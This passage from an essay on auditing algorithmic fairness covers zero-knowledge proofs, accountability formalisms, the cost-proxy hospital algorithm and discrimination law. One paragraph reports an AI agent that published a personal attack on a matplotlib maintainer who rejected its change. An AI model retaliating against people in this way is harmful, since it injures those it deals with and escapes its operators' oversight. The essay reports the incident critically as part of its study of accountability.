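2. A regulator names a property, such as a gap in shortlisting rates of at most five points, and the firm gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model has it.
3. For each applicant, the firm publishes commitments to the application and the decision, and proves that the committed model turns one into the other.
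4. The applicant checks this proof, checks that the sealed application is the one they sent, and checks that the sealed model is the one that passed the audit.
5. If the applicant challenges the decision, a court can order the firm to open the commitments, and any substitution will show.

Unlike a black-box audit, step 3 prevents the firm from passing with one model and then using another. It can also be the slowest step. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *FAIRZK* that a system called zkLLM takes 15 minutes to prove a single output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving one output for each of 1,000 applicants would take more than ten days.

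The steps cover only what happens between the application and the recorded decision. A recruiter may never call the people on the shortlist. The firm could also leave some applications out of the system, although an applicant who holds a signed receipt would notice that no decision followed.

### What the fairness proofs prove

Step 2 can be done by proving the model's decision for everyone in a dataset and then comparing the groups, but for a large model this takes an enormous number of slow proofs. FairZK, a system that Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2025, doesn't run the model on anyone. It calculates an upper limit on unfairness from the model's weights and two summary statistics for each feature: the difference between the two groups' averages (δ) and the largest distance between any person's value and their own group's average (Δ).

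Take logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. The curve never rises faster than ¼, so raising the total by 1 raises the score by at most ¼. From this, Zhang and colleagues derive

gap in average scores ≤ ¼ × |w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …| + ½ × (|w₁|Δ₁ + |w₂|Δ₂ + …),

where the w's are the weights. Suppose the only feature is experience, with a weight of 0.2 per year. Men average one year more than women, and nobody is more than three years from their group's average. The limit is ¼ × 0.2 × 1 + ½ × 0.2 × 3 = 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. Most of it comes from the spread of experience within each group, and that part would remain even if the averages were equal. A single applicant with forty years' experience would raise the limit above 1, where it excludes nothing, since no two scores can differ by more than 1.

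FairZK carries a similar limit through a neural network, layer by layer. It proved the result for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Part of the speed comes from checking answers inside the proof instead of computing them there. For example, to prove that 9 is the largest number in a hidden list, it is enough to prove that 9 is in the list and that subtracting any number in the list from 9 never gives a negative result.

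Zhang and colleagues found that their limits correlate closely with the measured fairness of models, which makes the limits useful for comparing models. But the researchers treat the gap in average scores as the gap in decisions, and, as with individual fairness, close scores can still lead to opposite decisions. A firm could divide every weight in its logistic regression by ten, which would cut the limit to a tenth without changing any decision at a threshold of 0.5. A regulator who wants demographic parity in the shortlist therefore shouldn't accept this certificate as proof.

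Other systems prove properties closer to what people usually mean by fairness, but have handled smaller models. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a certificate of individual fairness for fully connected networks, designed to suit zero-knowledge proofs. OATH, by Olive Franzese and colleagues, addresses group fairness using about 7,600 proofs of the model's decisions instead of a million. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, whose main results are for local robustness.

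| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | individual fairness | 130 | several minutes |
| OATH | group fairness, from a sample of decisions | 62,000 | about four days (estimated) |
| FairZK | a limit on the gap in average scores | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | the same prediction for all inputs close to a given one | 2.9 million | 5 minutes |

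The figures for FairProof and OATH come from Zhang and colleagues, whose system competes with both. The times are also for different tasks, since FairZK's proof covers a whole population and PANDA's covers only the inputs close to a given one.

PANDA adapts a method that existing verifiers use on models they can inspect. The method encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. Finding good lines takes a long search, so the firm does that privately and proves only that the lines it found are valid, which means proving four inequalities for each neuron. Anyone can check the proof in about ten seconds. Both PANDA and FairZK work on whole numbers, so the firm has to round the model's weights. The certificate applies to the rounded model, so the firm should use that model for its decisions.

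### Fixed test data and fresh applicants

A proof about a fixed file of past applicants doesn't cover future applicants. If the firm had chosen its model without knowing the file, results for the two groups would differ only by ordinary sampling error, but many audits use public datasets or show the firm the test data beforehand. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit with over 99% accuracy and then be right less than 30% of the time on fresh data from the same source.

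They propose a stronger definition of security. A firm should pass the audit if and only if its model has the required property in the population the data come from, within a small error that the auditor can calculate. For the shortlist, this means the audit must be very likely to fail any model whose true gap is clearly above five points, however the firm produced it.

To meet the definition, the test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. The firm and auditor can ensure this if the firm publishes its commitment before the auditor draws and reveals a new sample. The earlier sample of 3,506 people per group gives its 95% confidence only if the data are independent in this way. Luck and colleagues prove that a general protocol built on this principle meets their definition for any property the auditor wants to certify.

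This makes audits more work, because the auditor can't safely reuse a test set once the firm has seen a substantial part of it. Each retrained model therefore needs a new commitment and new people to test it on. Luck and colleagues, who include OATH's lead author, judge that OATH and FairProof already avoid the problem, since both keep checking while the model is in use. FairZK has a different defence, a certificate that holds for every population that fits the summary facts. A third party can calculate those facts from a dataset that the firm never sees, but someone still has to confirm that the firm's applicants fit them.

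In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can directly certify a model's performance on unseen data, because the distribution of those data is unknown, and that even test accuracy can mislead. They instead certify directional sharpness, which measures how much the model's training error rises under a series of small changes to its weights. For one image classifier, this proof took 89 minutes, whereas proving every step of the training would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours.

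In their experiments, directional sharpness predicted performance on new data better than earlier measures of this kind, and it flagged some bad models that test accuracy had missed. They are right that a good average on a test set can hide rare failures. But for a claim about an average, such as a shortlisting rate, a fresh random sample lets us calculate the error without knowing the distribution. Directional sharpness doesn't provide that error, and their method assumes that the firm hasn't tampered with the training data. The method seems better suited to catching badly trained models than to checking whether a firm stayed within five points.

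### Finding who broke the rules

If a check fails, the forum needs to know whom to blame. Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt (2010) defined this for cryptographic protocols, such as electronic voting systems, in *Accountability*. Their definition adds a judge, a procedure that looks at the evidence and may issue a verdict that certain parties broke the protocol. A protocol is accountable for a goal if the judge meets two conditions:

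- Fairness: the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol, except with negligible probability.
- Completeness: whenever the goal fails because someone misbehaved, the judge blames at least one party that did, except with a small stated probability.

"Fairness" here refers to protecting the accused, not to the treatment of groups. The conditions also distinguish accountability from verifiability, a weaker property that lets observers tell that something went wrong but not necessarily who caused it.

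If the firm in the shortlisting scheme publishes a proof that fails the check, the judge can safely blame the firm, because an honest firm can always produce a valid proof. But if an applicant complains that no proof arrived and the firm insists that it sent one, the judge can conclude only that one of them is lying. If the protocol instead requires the firm to post every proof on a public board by a deadline, a missing proof is evidence against the firm alone. Designers can therefore often help the judge narrow the blame by changing where messages are sent.

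Kroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a court orders a firm to open a commitment, but the firm claims to have lost the key or turns out to have sealed meaningless data. The court then knows that the firm misbehaved but not what it was hiding. They suggest that the court could assume the worst, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

These verdicts depend on the protocol's definition of honest behaviour. If the rule is discriminatory and everyone follows it, the judge blames nobody.

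### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, asked a broader question that doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. Their answer uses a causal model like the ones in counterfactual fairness. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. If the person's action wasn't a cause at all, the degree is 0.

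Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had switched sides, the score would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins by 6 to 5, k is 0 and each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1. The degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1 in either case, so they can't be used as shares of a fine without adjustment.

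Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, to take account of what people knew. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

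These numbers are easy to calculate once everyone agrees on the causal model, but records of a decision may not be enough to determine which model is right. Suppose an applicant needs approval from both the firm's software and a recruiter, and the log shows that both rejected the applicant.

| What the recruiter did | If only the software had said yes | Responsibility of the software's maker |
|---|---|---|
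| made an independent judgement | still rejected, so k = 1 | 1/2 |
| copied the software's answer | shortlisted, so k = 0 | 1 |

The log is the same in both cases. A cryptographic commitment can guarantee that nobody has altered it, but can't show whether the recruiter thought about the decision.

The calculation also needs norms from outside. Suppose the rule requiring five years of unbroken employment rejects a woman because of a career break. She would have been shortlisted without the break, so her responsibility for the rejection is 1, the same as that of the manager who chose the rule. Most people would blame the manager and not the applicant because they think people may take career breaks and firms shouldn't penalise them for it, but the formula includes neither belief. If blame also depends on what the manager should have known, it needs another norm, such as a standard for whether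 a competent employer would have checked how the rule affected women.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tries to measure something closer to intention by comparing what an autonomous system did with what it could have done. Suppose the safest possible way of driving would hit a pedestrian with a probability of 1%, the most dangerous way with 41%, and the car's actual way with 11%. The car's agency is the range between the lowest and highest probabilities, 41 − 1 = 40 percentage points. Its intention quotient is how far along that range the actual probability falls, (11 − 1)/40 = 0.25. When agency is small, the system could hardly have affected the outcome, so the quotient means little. The term "intention" is too strong, because a clumsy system and a malicious one could have the same quotient. But investigators who accept the model of the car and the pedestrian can use the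 calculation to distinguish an unavoidable accident from one that better driving would have prevented.

### When no one can answer

All of these methods assume that the forum has somebody to question. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave it with nobody. They list 20 conditions that contribute to this, drawn from 15 papers and interviews with 27 specialists. The conditions include responsibility spread over many firms, decisions that nobody can trace, and officials who are responsible on paper but have no power to intervene. Blaming the AI system doesn't help, since no one can sue, fine or imprison it. One interviewee compared this to a dog bite, for which the victim would sue the owner.

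Nguyen and colleagues' main case involves OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. One such agent proposed a change to the programming library matplotlib. After a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had accounts and a blog under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The software's licence disclaimed liability. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

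The researchers describe accountability in such arrangements as unachievable "regardless of effort", but also say it can become possible if the arrangement changes. This makes the first claim much weaker than it sounds, because identifying the operator or changing the licence would change the arrangement. The count of 17 rests on their own reading of three public sources and doesn't show how serious each condition was.

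The case still exposes a gap in the cryptographic approach. A commitment binds whoever holds the key, but an anonymous operator can freely abandon one key and create another. If websites had required agents to have a signature from a registered operator, the maintainer would have known whom to complain to. But the signature wouldn't have shown why the agent wrote the attack, or how far the operator should be held responsible for something they may not have foreseen.

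## Whether the formulas capture what law and ethics require

If a firm commits to a discriminatory rule and follows it faithfully, the judge in a cryptographic protocol blames nobody. A system can likewise satisfy a formula for fairness or transparency and still do what people were complaining about. Critics think this gap makes such formulas a poor guide to policy. Defenders think that writing down even a crude criterion exposes choices that human judgement would hide. Both sides can cite an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

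### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unlike most outside auditors, they had the inputs, the scores, the outcome the model was trained to predict, and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital.

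The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The model didn't use race. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, assuming that cost reflects need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients had more trouble getting care and less trust in the health system. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

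Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could fully achieve this, because the simulation used each patient's actual health in the year being predicted. The researchers also trained new models, whose results are a better guide to what a hospital could do. Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest scorers when the model was trained to predict chronic conditions, compared with 14.1% when it was trained on cost.

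### Which formulas would have revealed the problem

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Change only the patient's race | passes, because race isn't an input |
| Demographic parity | fails, but in Black patients' favour |
| Calibration within groups, with cost as the outcome | passes, roughly |
| Calibration within groups, with health as the outcome | fails |
| Equal opportunity, with health as the outcome | probably fails |
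| Counterfactual fairness | depends on the causal model |

A check for demographic parity would have misled the hospital. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. White patients had an impact ratio of 0.63, so an auditor using the four-fifths rule would have flagged the tool as unfair to them. Enforcing equal selection rates would then have cut the Black share of selected patients to 11.9%.

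A check of calibration on cost would have been reassuring, because Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The check that revealed the problem used the same idea with a different outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues required

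average health of Black patients with score s = average health of white patients with score s, for every s.

Anyone with the medical records could have calculated this, but first someone had to doubt that cost was a good measure of need. Under the causal definition, a modeller who drew an arrow from race to access to care, and another from access to cost, would have found the algorithm unfair, but would have had to suspect the problem to draw those arrows. Better verification would not have helped either, because calibration on cost was the wrong property to prove.

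### Measuring a contested concept

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, see this as a failure of measurement. Need is what social scientists call a construct, something nobody can observe directly. To use it in a model, someone has to operationalise it by choosing observable quantities to stand in for it and assuming how they relate to it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms in this field come from a mismatch between a construct and its stand-in.

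They recommend testing measurements for reliability and validity, as social scientists do. A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when the thing measured hasn't changed. For example, one experienced New York teacher received an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit system also measured income unreliably, because the result depended on the day a person claimed. It counted wages over a rolling month from that day, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. A measurement is valid if it captures the right thing. In the hospital case, comparing scores with patients' actual health tested validity, but checking how accurately the model predicted cost did not.

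Fairness is a construct too, and Jacobs and Wallach call it essentially contested, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting views of what it is. On this account, the two measures in the COMPAS dispute, equal error rates and predictive parity, expressed different values, so no further data could have decided between them. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about those values openly, because the people a system affects most are often shut out of mathematical debate.

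This seems right about the choice of criterion. It applies less once a legislature or a firm has chosen one, because whether a system meets a stated criterion is mostly a factual question. But the hospital case shows that the outcome variable needs as much scrutiny as the criterion, and the people who choose the variable often don't notice that they are making a moral decision.

### What lies outside the model

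*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes the broader objection that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as a court or a labour market, so calling a model fair on its own is a category error. Computer scientists are trained to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore what surrounds it.

One example is a risk score that a judge is free to ignore. Suppose a tool is guaranteed to recommend release at equal rates for two groups, and it recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each. If judges follow every recommendation for the first group but overrule a quarter of the recommended releases for the second, the court releases 60% of the first group and 45% of the second. The guarantee still holds for the tool's recommendations, but not for the court's decisions.

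An auditor can repair this particular mistake by applying the group criteria to the judges' decisions instead of the tool's recommendations. The harder part of the objection concerns the meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues identify three features that formulas tend to lose:

- It is procedural. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but another who fires the same person for poor work may not, although the outcome is identical.
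- It depends on context. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant may matter more than wrongly interviewing a weak one, while in a criminal court the worst mistake may be to jail someone harmless.
- It is open to dispute. Courts, legislatures and campaigners change what counts as discrimination, and a definition fixed in code takes a side in that argument without a public process.

Causal definitions capture some of the first feature because they cover the reason for a decision as well as its result. The third feature seems to concern who should write a specification and how often to revise it. Statutes also fix definitions for a time, but legislatures debate them in public, whereas a vendor can change a tolerance without telling anyone.

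### When parity makes people worse off

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018) accept in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that mathematics can guide decisions, but they think the popular fairness criteria are the wrong mathematics to use. Their main example is screening for diabetes with a blood test, where there are enough tests for everyone. The test is worthwhile only for people whose risk is at least 1.5%, because below that the inconvenience outweighs the benefit. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes, and the estimated risks are distributed differently in the two groups.

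| | Risk threshold for Asian Americans | Risk threshold for white Americans | Asian Americans screened | White Americans screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 1.5% | 1.5% | 81% | 69% |
| Demographic parity | 2.2% | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |

Under demographic parity, an Asian American with a 2% risk misses a test worth having, while a white American with a 1.2% risk takes one that isn't. Some members of both groups are worse off and nobody gains. Requiring equal false positive rates causes the same problem. With the single threshold, the rates are 79% and 67%, and closing that gap also means treating people against their interests.

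Economists call the underlying problem inframarginality. Whether a decision is right for a patient depends on what happens near the threshold, but selection and error rates also include patients far above it. These rates differ whenever the groups have different distributions of risk, even if the doctor applies the same standard to everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

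Leaving race out of the risk estimate doesn't help either. Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that ignores race underestimates their risk. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then works like a 3% threshold for Asian Americans and a 1% threshold for white Americans. Similarly, about 55% of women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Judges who read the score the same way for everyone would therefore hold women to a stricter standard.

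A criterion can also harm the group it seems meant to protect. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), requiring predictive parity in the COMPAS data lowers the threshold for non-white defendants and leads to more of them being detained. Higher-risk labels were correct for 63% of the Black defendants who received them and 59% of the white ones, and a court can equalise these rates by labelling more low-risk Black defendants as dangerous. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the wider habit of levelling down, in which a firm reaches equality by making the better-served group worse off.

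The diabetes example is convincing partly because it is an easy case. Everyone wants the same thing, testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested, and a blood test is fairly reliable. In college admissions, by contrast, places are scarce and people disagree about what admissions are for. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that several fairness criteria are harmful there too, because a college could usually admit a class that was both more diverse and better prepared by pursuing those aims directly. But that result assumes that the college can state its aims as something to maximise, and doing so raises the same disputes as stating a fairness criterion.

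Their preferred policy, one threshold on the best available estimate of risk, also resembles the hospital's, which applied the same cut-off to everyone using scores calibrated on cost. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) warned about this danger, which they call label bias, and pointed out that a bank could discriminate with calibrated scores by looking only at applicants' neighbourhoods. They recommend defining the outcome carefully, but concede that this is difficult for crime because records usually cover only arrests and convictions.

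### Reforming the decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, criticizes both sides of the COMPAS dispute for taking as given the difference in reoffending rates between groups and the policy of jailing people who seem risky. The two sides then argued about which error rate to equalize. Green calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness, after the principle of treating like cases alike at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also considers why the groups differ and how the decision affects people.

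This suggests two kinds of reform. A relational response reduces the disparities that exist before anyone reaches court, for example through housing and education, or by repealing laws that criminalised minorities' behaviour. A structural response makes an unfavourable decision less harmful. Several American jurisdictions have stopped detaining people before trial for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that reoffending did not increase. A court could also offer high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them.

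Chouldechova's sentencing formula shows how much a structural reform could achieve. If the penalty for a higher-risk label fell from twelve months to one, the average gap in sentences between Black and white defendants who would not have reoffended would shrink from about two and a half months to about six days, even though the theorem would still hold and the error rates would be as unequal as before.

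"Escape" is therefore a slightly misleading word for structural reform. Equal base rates would remove the conflict between the criteria, but achieving them could take generations, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime. The choice of formula also still matters when a decision offers help instead of punishment. The hospital program offered only help, but places were limited, and the algorithm directed that help away from sicker Black patients. Green still considers formal methods appropriate where neither the disparities nor the decision reflects or worsens a social hierarchy.

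### The case for writing the choice down

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, compare algorithms with the people who would otherwise decide. If a manager hires fewer women, a court has to work out why. The manager may lie or may not know, since people often invent reasons for their choices afterwards. Reading an algorithm's code isn't enough to understand it, but a court can run it again with one feature changed, which isn't possible with a manager's decision.

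Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that produces the screener from data. People have to choose an outcome for the trainer to predict, a set of inputs and a sample of past cases, and each choice leaves a record. An investigator can then ask which choice caused a disparity, or whether the disparity came from differences that existed before anyone applied. They see the danger in the people who make these choices. They also warn that discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now unless the law requires firms to keep the data and the model.

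Their approach sometimes favours using race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than the students deserve. A model given students' race can learn that Black students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it, while a model without that information will repeat the teachers' bias. They also cite a study of New York bail decisions, which found that an algorithm could in principle let the city jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most, because they make up nine in ten of those in jail.

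Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth make a related argument in their book *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019). Once people have defined accuracy and unfairness, a computer can calculate how much accuracy they must give up to reduce unfairness, and society can then choose among the possible trade-offs. Obermeyer and colleagues' new models offer a small set of such choices. The table describes the patients who scored in the top 3% under each model.

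| What the model learned to predict | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients would choose the first row, and one that wants to find sick patients would choose the last. Both aims make sense, but a hospital could hardly defend the first to patients as a way of finding those in greatest need. It has to defend that choice only because the table makes it visible.

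The manufacturer's response also supports the defenders. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Retraining a whole profession's judgement would have been far slower. But records allow scrutiny only if someone obtains them and asks the right question. Discovering this problem took researchers with unusual access, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that other companies may not be so cooperative.

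### How much the law specifies

Legislators, like computer scientists, must choose between exact rules, which are easy to check but may address the wrong thing, and vague rules, which can cover more but leave people unsure whether they comply.

| Law | What it makes exact | What it leaves to judgement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | the impact ratio and the groups | whether a low ratio is acceptable | in force |
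| American employment law (Title VII) | almost nothing numerical | whether a practice is necessary for the job | in force |
| EU discrimination law | nothing numerical | how large a gap counts, and whether it is justified | in force |
| EU AI Act | duties to look for bias and to inform users | which measure of bias, and how much is too much | rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027 |
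| Colorado's 2026 act | notices, deadlines and rights to review | what counts as influencing a decision | applies from 1 January 2027 |

New York City's law comes closest to a formula. It requires impact ratios, which compare selection rates, for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, so it covers the case of a firm that shortlists no Black women. Demographic parity also compares selection rates, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that legal frameworks often rely on it where no true outcome is available.

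However, the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 complies with the audit requirement once an independent auditor has calculated the ratio and the employer has published it. Many employers seem to publish nothing. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), looked for audit reports from 391 employers and found 18. Some of the others may not use software that the law covers, but outsiders can't tell, because each employer decides for itself whether it is covered.

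Federal employment law treats a disparity as the start of an inquiry. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The requirement had little to do with the work, so it was illegal whatever the company had intended. If a diploma had been necessary for the job, the same disparity would have been lawful. Selbst and colleagues describe the modern test as having three steps:

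1. The claimant shows a substantial disparity, for which the four-fifths rule has been a guide.
2. The employer may show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The claimant may still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decision to rescind its guidelines affects the first step but doesn't repeal the statute. A formula can also help with the third step, since a researcher can use it to search for another model that is as accurate and has a smaller gap. But since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Separate cut-offs are a popular way to satisfy the formulas, and equalized odds or demographic parity would often require them.

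### European law case by case

EU law prohibits a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It doesn't define "particular disadvantage" with a number. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that this is deliberate, and that courts decide from the context which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a gap matters.

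*Seymour-Smith*, a British case, shows how unpredictable this can be. Employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap that persisted for years might count. The House of Lords then decided by a majority that the gap had persisted long enough, but that the government had justified the rule. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, which passes the four-fifths rule. But women were 38% more likely than men to fail the requirement, so even a court that wanted a numerical test would have had to choose which ratio to use.

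Wachter and colleagues still propose that firms report a statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. In the earlier example of a firm with two positions, group b made up 13% of those rejected and 6% of those accepted for position one, and 97% and 86% for position two. Combining the positions hides this disadvantage, because group b made up 48% of all those rejected and 51% of all those accepted. The calculation is mechanical, but a court decides whether comparing people within each position is legitimate.

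A test of this kind might have suited the hospital algorithm better than an impact ratio, because a claimant could argue for comparing equally sick patients. The hospital could reply that the right comparison was between equally expensive patients, and a judge would have to choose. Because of this flexibility, a developer can't know in advance which comparison a court will accept.

### The AI Act and the right to an explanation

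Article 10 of the AI Act, in its original wording, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not specify a metric or a tolerance. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. A rejected applicant must instead rely on Article 86, which gives people a right, for certain decisions, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

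The details are supposed to come from technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard for bias, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias, and was still a draft in October 2026. If the final version lets each provider choose and justify its own measures, the provider will make the moral choice. If it fixes a measure and a tolerance, a technical committee will have made that choice for the whole Union.

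The Court of Justice has been more definite about explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. The customer asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, which grants a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

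Publishing an exact definition of the model would therefore not count as transparency for this purpose. But the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive reason, such as "with a guarantor, you would have got the loan". The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. They seem to rule out a plausible story written after the decision, and probably also an attribution averaged over models that the company doesn't use.

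Companies often refuse to explain their scores because the method is a trade secret. The Court held that they must then give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A zero-knowledge proof could help confirm that a secret model made the decision, but it would not explain the decision to the customer.

### What became of Colorado's duty

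In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive American state law on AI. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact, but the law gave no formula for it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, calling the term unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

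The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It repeals the old provisions and enacts new ones on automated decision-making technology, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that it also drops the requirements to run risk management programs, assess a system's impact and report to the attorney general.

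The new act regulates procedure instead. Companies must tell people when they use such technology for important decisions about matters like jobs, loans, housing and health care. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the technology's role. People can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and when somebody sues under those laws, the act sets out how to divide fault between the system's developer and the company using it. The act doesn't give individuals a new right to sue.

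The act is still vague without the disputed term. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor. The attorney general's first draft rules offered a stricter and a looser reading of this phrase. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) explains that the United States Chamber of Commerce wants a narrower reading than the one in the October draft. Crenshaw also objects that the state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. One could define influence as the share of decisions that would have been different without the system's output, but a company usually can't tell from its logs what its staff would have decided alone.

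California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Under Colorado's approach, people treated unfairly would have to notice it from the explanation they received. A patient whom the hospital algorithm passed over might have learned only that the predicted cost of their care was too low, which was true and sounds harmless. Human review might not have helped much either. Doctors made the final choice for many patients in that program, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of the algorithm's scores at the same rates. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.
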